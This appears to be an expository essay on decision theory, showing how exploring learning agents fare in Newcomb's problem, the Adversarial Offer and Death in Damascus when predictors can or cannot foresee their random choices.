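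Garrabrant finds the same failure in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent expects this and cooperates too, even in the rounds when the agent's exploration rule makes it defect. These defections earn the agent $3 instead of $2, so it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects as well, until both players usually get $1. The agent treats the opponent's move in each round as independent of its own, even though over many rounds the opponent has followed it from cooperation into defection. If the opponent could foresee the exploratory defections, it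 would defect in those rounds too, so the agent would earn only $1 from each and would keep cooperating.

Agents that learn by testing need not end up in mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their hypothesis-testing agents can settle on any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

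Garrabrant's post also contains the opposite case, in which the predictor is a second, much more powerful logical inductor instead of the agent's own market. This predictor can foresee when the agent will explore, so exploring the $5 earns about 105 points, including the large reward, while exploring the $10 earns about 10. The agent should therefore learn to take the $5, although the post has "10" here, apparently by mistake. The agent is the same in both cases, so the different result comes only from the predictor's ability to foresee its exploration.

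### A predictor that knows only the probability

The approximate simulator in the 10,000-round example makes the same prediction in every round. Aaronson describes a predictor that randomises instead, filling the opaque box with the same probability p that the player one-boxes.

At any p, one-boxing has an expected payoff of pM and two-boxing of pM + K. If p is 0.99, these are $990,000 and $991,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent one-boxes 9,900 times and can expect a full box in 9,801 of them. It two-boxes 100 times and can expect a full box in 99. The box is expected to be full 99% of the time whichever act the agent takes, so with enough rounds its records will show that two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average. They would show the same difference at p = 0.5 or p = 0.01.

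As the first section showed, however, the average payoff of the whole policy is pM + (1 − p)K, which is highest at p = 1. If the agent raises p by one percentage point, it gives up the $1,000 in one more round out of 100, which costs it an average of $10 a round. The predictor also fills the box in one more round out of 100, which adds an average of $10,000 a round. The net gain is $9,990 a round. When the agent compares its two acts, it counts the $10 but not the $10,000, because p is the same in all the rounds it compares.

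Suppose the agent lowers p by one percentage point whenever its records favour two-boxing, and stops at 0.01 so that it continues to explore. It will lower p all the way to 0.01. Each step looks like an improvement but reduces the agent's average payoff per round by $9,990, so the average falls from $990,010 to $10,990.

The agent gets the same averages from an exact simulator with the same two values of p. Whatever p is, an exact simulator pays M with probability p and K with probability 1 − p, for an average of pM + (1 − p)K. Each policy therefore earns the same average with either predictor. With the exact simulator, the million is there only when the agent one-boxes, so the agent learns that one-boxing earns more. With the predictor that knows only p, the agent finds the million just as often on average, but whether it is there in a given round is independent of the agent's choice in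 that round.

A commenter on Aaronson's post, who signs as Boaz, suggests thinking of the player's free choice as a choice of which circuit to run, where the circuit may include random elements. The player then hands the circuit to the predictor and has to accept the result. On this view the player should clearly hand over a circuit that one-boxes, and Aaronson agreed. An agent that learns the values of individual acts learns which act is better given the circuit the predictor already holds, so it never compares one circuit with another.

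### What value-learning agents can settle on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and reward. Many of its standard methods are value-based, meaning that the agent estimates how much reward each act will bring and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves several theorems about such agents in settings where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act.

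Their everyday example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. This experiment might well show that careful driving is better, because it avoids accidents and adds only a little time. But if a company then sells many cars that always drive carefully, people will learn this and may cut them off or refuse to give way. The cars' journeys then take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The other drivers are approximate simulators, since they know the car's policy but not what it will do on a given day.

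Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem uses the predictor that knows only p, with a prize of 10 and a sure sum of 5. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. Their main theorem concerns agents that satisfy two conditions. In the long run, the agent must almost always take an act whose estimated value is at or very near the highest, and if its policy settles down, its estimates must become accurate for that policy. Such an agent can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy, meaning that every act the policy includes is a best act given that the agent follows that policy. If the policy included an inferior act, the agent would eventually estimate that act's value as lower and move away from it.

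Always one-boxing fails this test because it earns 10 a round, while an agent known to follow it could get 15 by two-boxing. Any mixture of the two acts also fails, since two-boxing earns 5 more at every p. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always to two-box, which earns 5 a round, the least of any policy. Bell and colleagues show that several standard learning methods, including Q-learning, meet the accuracy condition if the agent tries every act infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable and the rewards change continuously with the policy.

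This result requires the agent to keep exploring. Bell and colleagues prove only that, if an agent eventually stops trying other acts, the acts its final policy still takes must be equally good. A policy that always takes the same act satisfies this trivially, so such an agent could one-box for ever and never learn that two-boxing pays more.

The theorems restrict which policies an agent can settle on, but they don't prove that it settles on any. Every problem in which rewards change continuously with the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but some agents can't settle on one. In Death in Damascus, for example, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the agent survives only if it is in the other. Death knows the agent's probabilities but not its random draw, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability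 one half. An agent that at any given time favours one city and only rarely explores the other can't settle on those probabilities, so its policy never settles.

In this game, the ratifiable policy is also the best one, so learning the values of acts need not lead to a bad policy. Bell and colleagues simulated an uneven version of the game, in which the best policy is to choose one city with probability 2/3. Their agents chose more randomly when the estimated values were close together, and became less random over time. The agents reliably found the best policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough. In Newcomb's problem, however, the ratifiable and best policies are at opposite extremes.

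An agent whose policy never settles may still take each act with a stable long-run frequency. Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent's exploration fades out and its frequencies converge, all the acts it takes with positive long-run frequency must be equally good when taken constantly. In their version of Newcomb's problem, constant one-boxing pays 10 and constant two-boxing pays 5, so such an agent must take one of the two acts in nearly all rounds.

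The theorems allow this act to be one-boxing. If the agent that judges acts by their average payoff over its whole history begins with a habit of one-boxing, each exploratory two-boxing pays about 15, which is 5 more than one-boxing. When the average for two-boxing rises above 10, the agent adopts it as its habit. If the predictor adapts at once, the next round pays about 5, the average drops back to 10 or below, and the agent soon returns to one-boxing. Habitual two-boxing therefore occurs only about as often as exploratory two-boxing, and both become rarer as exploration fades. The agent never settles on a policy of one-boxing, because it keeps switching away, but it one-boxes in almost every round. If the same agent begins with a habit of two-boxing, it finds that one-boxing pays nothing and keeps two-boxing. The agent's eventual earnings can therefore depend on its initial habit.

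Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, unlike theirs, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems. A program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and anyone who has its source code may be able to work out its probabilities, or estimate them by running it many times. When the predictor's accuracy is fixed, each act has an average payoff that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and an ordinary learning method will find the better act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each act, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent then learns to one-box, although this predictor is wrong as often as the approximate simulator against which it learned to two-box.

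## How small a prediction error is enough

Suppose 990 of 1,000 players one-box and the other 10 two-box. A predictor that predicts one-boxing for everyone, without examining anyone, is right 99% of the time but wrong about every two-boxer. Each two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000 and each one-boxer with $1,000,000, so two-boxing pays better. Similarly, if an agent habitually one-boxes but explores by two-boxing in 1% of rounds, the approximate simulator is right in 99% of rounds but wrong whenever the agent two-boxes.

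*Newcomb's many problems* (Levi 1978, first published in 1975) distinguishes two senses in which a predictor may be "highly accurate". It may be usually right over all players, or usually right both about those who one-box and about those who two-box. EDT needs the accuracy for each act, which can't be inferred from overall accuracy if one act is much more common than the other. According to Neal, Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution if we know only the predictor's overall accuracy. Neal replies that it is natural to stipulate the accuracy for each act, because this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many players choose each act.

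Neal's reply works well for ordinary players, but it requires a strong assumption when the player randomises. Suppose a predictor cannot foresee exploration at all, and expects one-boxing in a share s of rounds. It expects one-boxing equally often whichever act the agent takes, so it is right in a share s of the one-boxing rounds and a share 1 − s of the two-boxing rounds. Its accuracies on the two acts therefore add up to 100%, and cannot both be above one half. Wolpert and Benford prove the converse, that if a predictor has the same accuracy, above one half, on both acts, then the player's choice can be independent of the prediction only if the player always makes the same choice. Stipulating 99% accuracy on each act for an agent that explores therefore means assuming that the predictor foresees nearly all of its exploration.

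Wolpert and Benford go further and call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. In their view, one-boxers imagine a game where the predictor fixes its accuracy on each act, two-boxers imagine a game where the choice is independent of the prediction, and nobody can play both games at once. Neal objects that the two-boxers' game discards the problem's defining feature, the predictor's having some skill. The approximate simulator doesn't fit neatly into either game. It has skill, since its predictions change when the agent's habit changes, but while the habit stays the same, its predictions are independent of what the agent does.

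### How much overall error is safe

Let f₁ be the share of one-boxing rounds in which the opaque box is full, and f₂ the share of two-boxing rounds in which it is full. One-boxing then pays f₁M on average and two-boxing pays f₂M + K. One-boxing looks better when

f₁ − f₂ > K/M.

Call f₁ − f₂ the gap. With the usual amounts, it must exceed 0.001. Overall accuracy does not appear in this condition, but we can work out how high it must be to guarantee such a gap. Suppose the agent takes its rarer act in a share e of rounds and the predictor is wrong in a share d of all rounds.

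1. An error in a one-boxing round leaves the box empty, and an error in a two-boxing round fills it. Either kind narrows the gap, which equals 1 minus the error rate on one-boxing minus the error rate on two-boxing.
2. Errors on the rarer act do more damage. In 10,000 rounds with 100 exploratory acts, one error on an exploratory act adds 1/100 to the error rate for that act. An error in one of the other rounds adds only 1/9,900.
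3. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the rarer act. The error rate for that act is then d/e and the gap is 1 − d/e.
4. One-boxing is therefore sure to look better only if 1 − d/e > K/M, that is, if d < e(1 − K/M).

The result is the same whichever act is rarer. With e = 1%, the error must stay under 0.999%, so the predictor must be right in more than 99.001% of rounds. If the agent explores in 0.1% of rounds, the required accuracy rises to 99.9001%. No accuracy short of 100% is enough for every exploration rate. If the agent's exploration rate falls towards zero over time, the approximate simulator's overall accuracy approaches 100%, although it still mispredicts every exploratory act.

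An agent may still learn to one-box when the predictor's error rate exceeds the bound, if the errors fall on the act the agent takes more often. Suppose the agent one-boxes in 9,900 rounds out of 10,000, and the predictor fills the box in 100 of those rounds and in none of the others. The predictor is wrong in 98% of rounds, but one-boxing pays about $10,101 on average and two-boxing pays $1,000. If the agent takes each act half the time, the gap is 1 − 2d wherever the errors fall, which is 0.98 for any predictor that is right in 99% of rounds. Levi's distinction matters for an exploring agent because it takes one act much more often than the other.

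Neal raises a similar doubt about human players. The philosophy student in Neal's game show might have only just begun her studies, after a career in military intelligence. The predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being any good at predicting the few with her background. If she thinks she is atypical, she has no reason to take 99% as the probability that it is right about her. Neal adds that such doubts are harder to sustain when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, since she would have to belong to a very small group of exceptions. An agent that habitually one-boxes and explores in 1% of rounds can't dismiss the doubt this way, because the rounds that matter for estimating what two-boxing yields are exactly the 1% that the predictor may get wrong.

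### Why rare acts magnify errors

The division by e is an instance of a more general result. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) studies efficient algorithms for estimating under logical uncertainty. It calls one optimal if no other efficient algorithm has a mean squared error smaller by more than a negligible amount.

By one of Kosoy's theorems, dividing one optimal estimate by another gives an optimal conditional estimate, such as the expected payoff given that the agent two-boxes. In that example, the first estimate is of the payoff, counted as zero whenever the agent does not two-box, and the second is of the probability of two-boxing. The margin of error the theorem allows is larger by a factor of one over the probability of the condition, which is 100 for an act the agent takes 1% of the time. Calibration also weakens for rare events, though more slowly, as one over the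 square root of their probability. The forum post *Musings on Exploration* points out that exploring agents therefore know less about the acts they rarely take than about the ones they take often.

The same division magnifies the effect of the approximate simulator's errors. In 10,000 rounds, the simulator wrongly fills 100 boxes, which adds an average of $10,000 a round, or 1% of the prize. But the agent receives all of that money in the 1% of rounds in which it two-boxes. Dividing $10,000 by 0.01 gives an extra $1,000,000 for each of those rounds.

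The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but Kosoy's theorem is about errors in the agent's own estimates. Here the agent's estimates are correct and the predictor makes the errors, so more data would not help the agent.

Kosoy's work also suggests why a predictor might be unable to do better. If certain problems are as hard as is widely assumed, some logically random bits are easy to generate, and Kosoy proves that the constant estimate 1/2 is optimal for them. If the agent's exploration is equally hard to foresee, the optimal estimate is presumably a 99% probability of one-boxing in every round. A predictor that used that estimate would be as accurate overall as any efficient predictor, and the gap would still be zero.

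### One foreseen act in a thousand

An accuracy of 99.001% sounds demanding. But a simulator that foresees no exploration at all is already right in 99% of rounds, so it falls short by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Suppose that a predictor foresees a share q of the exploratory acts and predicts the agent's habit in all other rounds. If the agent habitually one-boxes, then:

- one-boxing pays M;
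- two-boxing pays K in the share q of exploratory rounds that the predictor foresees and M + K in the rest, for an average of (1 − q)M + K.

If the agent habitually one-boxes, one-boxing looks better when q > K/M, where q is the share of exploratory acts the predictor foresees, K is the sum in the transparent box and M is the sum that may be in the opaque box. The condition is the same if the agent habitually two-boxes, because two-boxing then pays K and exploratory one-boxing pays qM on average. With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, the predictor has to foresee just over 0.1% of the exploratory acts. The threshold is this low because an agent that explores by two-boxing gains only $1,000, and loses $1,000,000 if the predictor foresees it.

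The threshold depends on the stakes but not on how often the agent explores. Neal notes that some versions of Newcomb's problem make the prize only 100 or 10 times the sure sum, perhaps to make it more plausible that a player values money in proportion to its amount. The table gives the thresholds for these versions and for a prize of twice the sure sum, the ratio Bell and colleagues use.

| Prize M compared with K | Share q of exploratory acts the predictor must foresee | Overall error that is always safe at e = 1% | Accuracy needed if it is equal for both acts |
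|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | more than 0.1% | below 0.999% | above 50.05% |
| 100 times | more than 1% | below 0.99% | above 50.5% |
| 10 times | more than 10% | below 0.9% | above 55% |
| 2 times | more than 50% | below 0.5% | above 75% |

A predictor that tries to predict exploration will probably also raise false alarms. If it wrongly predicts two-boxing in a share f of the rounds in which the agent one-boxes, the gap is q − f, which has to exceed K/M. A predictor that predicts two-boxing in a random 1% of rounds will be right about 1% of the exploratory acts by luck, ten times the share it would need if it raised no false alarms. But f is also 1%, so the gap is zero. Aaronson's predictor, which knows only the agent's probabilities, is of this kind.

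These thresholds also assume that the agent has enough data for its averages to be accurate. The agent that reviews its habit every 10,000 rounds explores in only 100 of them. If it habitually one-boxes and the predictor foresees one of those 100 explorations, its average for two-boxing falls to $991,000 and it keeps its habit. If it habitually two-boxes, one foreseen exploration raises its average for one-boxing to $10,000, and it switches to one-boxing. If the predictor foresees none of the 100, the agent chooses two-boxing in either case.

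The agent's next habit depends on whether the predictor foresees at least one of the 100 acts. Suppose the predictor has an independent chance q of foreseeing each act. If q is 0.2%, twice the threshold, the predictor foresees at least one act only about 18% of the time, and the agent spends most of its time two-boxing. For the agent to choose one-boxing at 95% of its reviews, q needs to be about 3%. An agent that kept a long-run average for each act under each habit would need much less foresight, because its records would eventually include the rare foreseen acts.

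### Noise in every round and errors on the random steps

The table compares five predictors, including the approximate simulator and an exact simulator with 1% noise in its output, for an agent that habitually one-boxes and explores by two-boxing in 1% of rounds. Both simulators make about 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, but only about one of the noisy exact simulator's errors occurs in a round where the agent explores.

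| Predictor | Right overall | Box full when agent one-boxes | Box full when agent two-boxes | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 1% noise | 99% | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Exact, 30% noise | 70% | 70% | 30% | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| Approximate, no noise | 99% | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Approximate, 1% noise | 98.02% | 99% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
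| Approximate, foresees 1% of exploratory acts | 99.01% | 100% | 99% | $1,000,000 | $991,000 |

The agent learns to one-box against an exact simulator that is wrong in 30% of rounds, but to two-box against an approximate one that is wrong in 1%. Noise that reverses each prediction with probability n multiplies the gap by 1 − 2n. An exact simulator starts with a gap of 1, so the agent continues to one-box until the noise reaches 49.95%. The approximate simulator's gap is zero at any noise level.

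Noise makes little difference even when the predictor has only slight foresight. The condition becomes q(1 − 2n) > K/M, so 1% noise raises the threshold for q from 0.1% to about 0.102%, and 25% noise raises it to 0.2%.

The difference between the two kinds of error grows as the agent explores less. With 1% noise in every round, the gap is 0.98 whether the agent explores in 10% of rounds or in 0.01%. Suppose instead that the predictor's overall accuracy stays at 99.5% and all its errors fall on exploratory acts. If the agent explores in 10% of rounds, the predictor misses one exploratory act in 20 and the gap is 0.95. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds, the predictor misses half of the exploratory acts and the gap is 0.5. If the agent explores in only 0.5% of rounds, the predictor misses every exploratory act and the agent learns to two-box.

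### What the predictor knows that the agent does not

So far the predictor has either foreseen an exploratory act or missed it completely. It might instead have partial evidence, and so consider exploration more likely in some rounds than in others. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) gives an exact condition for this case. It separates the part of a player that forms beliefs from the part that decides, so the player can be uncertain about its own choice. The predictor and the player start from the same priors, and the predictor has all the player's data and possibly more. The predictor uses its data to compute a probability ω (omega) that the player will one-box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. This is like Aaronson's rule, except that ω can reflect data the player does not have.

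Let p be the player's own probability that it will one-box. It equals the player's expectation of ω, because the player would adopt the predictor's better-informed probability if it learned it. Let σ² be the variance of ω, as the player sees it. Hoang's result follows in four steps:

1. Once ω is given, the player's act and the filling of the box are independent. The player one-boxes with probability ω and the box is full with probability ω, so both happen with probability ω².
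2. The average of ω² is p² + σ². Dividing by p gives the probability that the box is full if the player one-boxes, which is p + σ²/p.
3. In the same way, the probability that the box is full if the player two-boxes is p − σ²/(1 − p).
4. The gap between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). The player should therefore prefer one-boxing if and only if K/M ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of the act, so the ratio measures how much of the player's uncertainty about its act the predictor's extra data would remove. If the predictor has no extra data, σ² is zero and the player should two-box, however small K is. If the extra data always make the predictor almost certain, the ratio is close to 1 and the player should one-box unless K is nearly as large as M. With the usual amounts, the player should one-box if the extra data account for more than 0.1% of the variance. Hoang also proves that more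 data never reduce σ².

Hoang's condition gives almost the same threshold for the exploring agent as before. Suppose the agent one-boxes except when it explores, and the predictor's extra data let it foresee a share q of the exploratory acts. Then ω is 0 in those rounds and (1 − e)/(1 − eq) in all others, which is slightly above 99% when e is 1%. The ratio σ²/(p(1 − p)) is q(1 − e)/(1 − eq), or nearly q, so the predictor has to foresee about 0.101% of exploratory acts instead of 0.1%. The thresholds differ because Hoang's predictor sometimes leaves the box empty at random even when it has no sign of exploration.

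The condition depends on the assumption that the predictor knows everything the player knows. If each has data that the other lacks, Hoang expects the same general pattern but does not prove it. If the player has all of the predictor's data, it can work out ω. It should then two-box, provided that whether the box is filled is independent of the player's act, given what the player knows.

Applying the result to logical randomness takes a further step, because Hoang's player is an ideal Bayesian, who would already know every digit of pi and so would know when it was going to explore. For a player with limited computing power, digits that only the predictor has computed would have to count as extra data. Hoang does allow for players who are not ideal Bayesians, and suggests that the prediction need only remain strongly correlated with the act given everything the player knows. But with the usual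 amounts, the formula requires a correlation of only about 0.03 between ω and the act. A simulator with time to compute just one in every 500 of the digits that trigger exploration would have more than enough extra data to make one-boxing the better choice.

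## Games in which a randomising agent loses money

In Newcomb's problem, a learning agent does better when the predictor can foresee its random choices. In other games, the agent would rather be unpredictable, so a simulator can hurt it by reproducing even some of its random bits.

An agent can also lose money in these games, rather than just miss a gain. The agent that learns to two-box gets about $1,000 a round instead of $1 million, but it still ends up richer than it started, and nobody else receives the missing million. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a game in which an agent could walk away at no cost but chooses to hand money to someone else. Newcomb's problem doesn't easily yield one, because a CDT agent that expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play. A game that earns its organiser a profit is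 also harder than Newcomb's problem to dismiss as something nobody is likely to meet, because the organiser has a reason to look for players.

### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, the Adversarial Offer, a buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. To begin with, the buyer has no random device whose outcome she couldn't predict.

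Whichever box he buys contains $3 only if the seller was wrong. On average it holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses $0.25. EDT tells him to buy nothing. CDT tells him to buy a box, for the following reason:

1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted the first and the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. These add up to 1.
2. The first box is full unless she predicted it, which has probability p₀ + p₂. The second is full with probability p₀ + p₁.
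3. Those two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
4. The buyer cannot affect what is in the boxes, so CDT values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a gain of at least $0.50.

Once he has paid, the buyer knows which box he took, and even a CDT agent then values it at only $0.75.

With a $3 prize, the seller makes a profit if she is wrong less than a third of the time. A smaller prize lets her profit with more errors, and a CDT buyer will still buy as long as the prize is above $2. Any accuracy above one half is therefore enough for her to profit. For example, a seller who is right 51% of the time could offer a prize of $2.02. The buyer then expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average.

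A defender of CDT could object that nobody can predict a CDT agent even that well. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

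### Random bits that the seller can partly reproduce

Suppose the buyer always buys a box and picks it by pseudorandom bits, such as whether a remote digit of pi is odd. In a share s of rounds, the seller has time to compute the digit too, and the box he picks is empty. In the other rounds she has to guess, so his box holds $3 half the time. His average result is

(1 − s) × $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50s.

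He loses money once s exceeds one third.

| Share s of rounds in which the seller has the bits | Seller is right | What CDT expects | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 1/3 | 67% | +$0.50 | $0 |
| 1/2 | 75% | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 1 | 100% | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |

CDT gives the same estimate in every row. Until he computes the digit, the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to have filled either box, and under CDT he holds that belief fixed while he considers buying. Under EDT he treats his own pick as evidence of hers, so his estimates are those in the last column, and he stops buying when s exceeds one third.

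If the buyer chooses by tossing a physical coin, s stays at zero and the seller loses $0.50 a round. But CDT gives the buyer no reason to use a coin. If his choice cannot affect what is in the boxes, tossing a coin is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better one. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, a CDT agent may break ties by alphabetical order, and an extra cent in one box may remove the tie.

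Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent keeps one habit for 10,000 rounds, explores in 1% of them and then adopts whichever act paid best. It starts by buying nothing, and the seller foresees its habit but not its exploration. She therefore fills both boxes in every round, and each of the agent's 100 exploratory purchases earns it $2, so it makes a habit of buying, say, the first box. If the seller adapts at once, she now fills only the second. Over the next 10,000 rounds the agent loses $1 in 9,900 of them, breaks even in the 50 in which it explores buying nothing, and gains $2 in the 50 in which it explores the second box. Having lost $9,800 overall, it switches to the second box, which paid best, then loses another $9,800 and switches back. Buying nothing never looks best, because the box that the agent doesn't usually buy is always full.

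Against an exact simulator, every purchase costs this agent $1, so it learns to buy nothing and loses only $100 in 10,000 rounds, through exploration. A seller who could simulate the agent exactly would earn far more by ignoring the agent's random bits. The agent could protect itself by pooling its records, since after one period with each box, both would average about −$0.97.

### Paying to avoid the offer

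A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer build one by adding an earlier step to their game. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her $0.20 to cancel the sale, but he cannot commit to what he will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a CDT buyer forecasts his Tuesday choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

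In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one-boxing before the predictor examines the player, and two-boxing afterwards. A causalist might therefore say that such changes of mind are harmless. But in that problem the player loses causal influence over the box between the two decisions, and Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such loss occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses a similar change of mind in other decisions where causal and evidential estimates differ. A bookmaker offers one bet together with the act, when the agent relies on its causal estimate, and a second just afterwards, when it relies on its evidential estimate.

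The agent could instead follow on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. It then avoids the Dutch book, but still buys a box if the Tuesday offer is the only one. The agent could also use several sets of probabilities and judge each box by the worst of them. It then declines both boxes and can still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Both repairs keep the causal view of the boxes, but the agent no longer simply maximises expected money. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses risk aversion to answer a closely related case, the Frustrater, but leaves open what causalists should say about unstable decisions in general.

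### A guessing game that repeats

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a game in which a player can keep losing for ever. In each round the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves the game. If a predictor predicted the answer correctly, the player loses 1 and plays again. If the prediction was wrong, the player wins 3 and the game ends.

Whatever a CDT player believes about the prediction, at least one of the two answers seems to have at least a 50% chance of differing from it. That answer seems worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the player never leaves. Against a perfect predictor, it loses 1 in every round. If the predictor is right with probability r, the player loses an average of r/(1 − r) times before its win. It breaks even on average at r = 3/4 and loses an average of 96 overall at r = 0.99. If the player picks its answers using pseudorandom bits, and the predictor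 reproduces a share s of them and guesses the rest at even odds, then r = (1 + s)/2. The player therefore loses money on average when s is above one half.

Textbook CDT treats the next prediction as independent of the player's next answer, so even after a thousand losses in a row, the player gives at least one answer a chance of one half or more of not matching the prediction. The player can still conclude that the predictor is excellent at predicting other people. Armstrong has proposed a modified causal theory for such cases.

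LICDT, which learns causal effects from its exploratory rounds, can learn to leave the game when the simulator is exact. Such a simulator also predicts the exploratory answers, so the agent finds that either answer loses 1. If the simulator predicts only the agent's usual answer, the agent finds that the other answer wins 3, and it has no reason to leave.

### Death in Damascus and stable choices

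In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus, an example that Bell and colleagues used. Armendt (2019) quotes their story in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because their appointment was in Aleppo all along. Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions.

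If the man becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should expect Death there and would rather stay, but if he becomes confident that he will stay, he would rather flee. A choice is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent knows he will make it, so neither of the man's choices is ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer, no option is ratifiable if the buyer cannot randomise. A buyer who expects to buy one box will think the other is better, and a buyer who expects to buy neither will think both are worth buying.

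Armendt and other causalists reply that a CDT agent should keep deliberating until its beliefs settle. In Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the man values his life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. If he starts out 90% sure that he will stay, staying seems worth $100 and fleeing $899. That makes him more inclined to flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo. He stops when he is 50.05% confident of staying, where the two options look equally good. According to Harper, he has then reasoned himself into "becoming a chance device", and a mixed choice with these odds is ratifiable. The process resembles a deterministic agent's rule of going left whenever it predicts that it will go right.

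In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz gives the same advice for the Adversarial Offer, that the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes and let something other than deliberation settle the choice. If the seller cannot foresee how it will be settled, the buyer gains $0.50 on average and does better than an EDT agent who buys nothing.

This reply works only to the extent that the final draw stays hidden from Death. Levinstein and Soares let the man toss a mental coin that looks random to him but that Death can predict. He then dies every time, and almost half the time he has also paid $1 to flee. If Death reproduces a share s of the draws, the man survives with probability (1 − s)/2. But whatever s is, a CDT agent settles on the same odds for the draw and expects about a 50% chance of survival.

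A bookmaker can make money from that mistake. *Death in Damascus*, a page from the online encyclopedia Arbital, adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. At even odds, the ticket seems worth $5.50. If Death foresees every draw, the ticket never pays and the bookmaker keeps the dollar. The bookmaker profits on average whenever s is above 9/11, or about 82%.

### A coin that CDT will not pay for

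In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells the toss of a coin that Death cannot foresee. Death still foresees everything else, including whether the agent buys the toss. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the merchant's fee a small amount d. If q is the agent's probability that Death is in Damascus, CDT values the options as follows:

- going to Aleppo is worth 10q;
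- staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − q);
- buying the toss is worth 5 − d.

For a CDT agent, the expected values of going to the two cities always average 5, so at least one city is worth 5 or more and the agent never buys the toss. An EDT agent expects certain death in either city and would pay any fee below 5. Buying seems sensible, since it raises the chance of survival from zero to one half.

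In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu (2018) defends CDT. Lu first replies that an agent that can randomise in its head for free has no reason to pay a merchant. In a blog post, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz works out when this is true by separating the coin from whatever settles the agent's indecision.

| What Death can foresee | CDT's average | EDT's average |
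|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases, where the agent's indecision randomises its choice for free, as a coin would. Ahmed's game is the third case. This is also the natural case for a computer program, because the program breaks ties by a computation that an exact simulator reproduces.

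Lu doubts that an agent could reasonably believe itself to be in the third case. Death might rely on statistics about the agent's past, but these are little help in predicting a unique encounter. Or he might simulate the agent's thinking, but Lu argues that this would take him only as far as the point of indecision, since the final act seems random even to the agent. This second argument does not account for logical randomness, which a simulator with more computing time can reproduce.

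The coin can be worth buying even if Death is far from a perfect predictor. If he reproduces a share s of the agent's own draws, free randomising is worth 5(1 − s), and the merchant's coin is better whenever the fee d is less than 5s. With a life worth $1,000 and a fee of $1, the coin is better if Death reproduces more than 0.2% of the draws. The agent would be justified in refusing it only if it were almost sure that Death had no insight into its tie-breaking.

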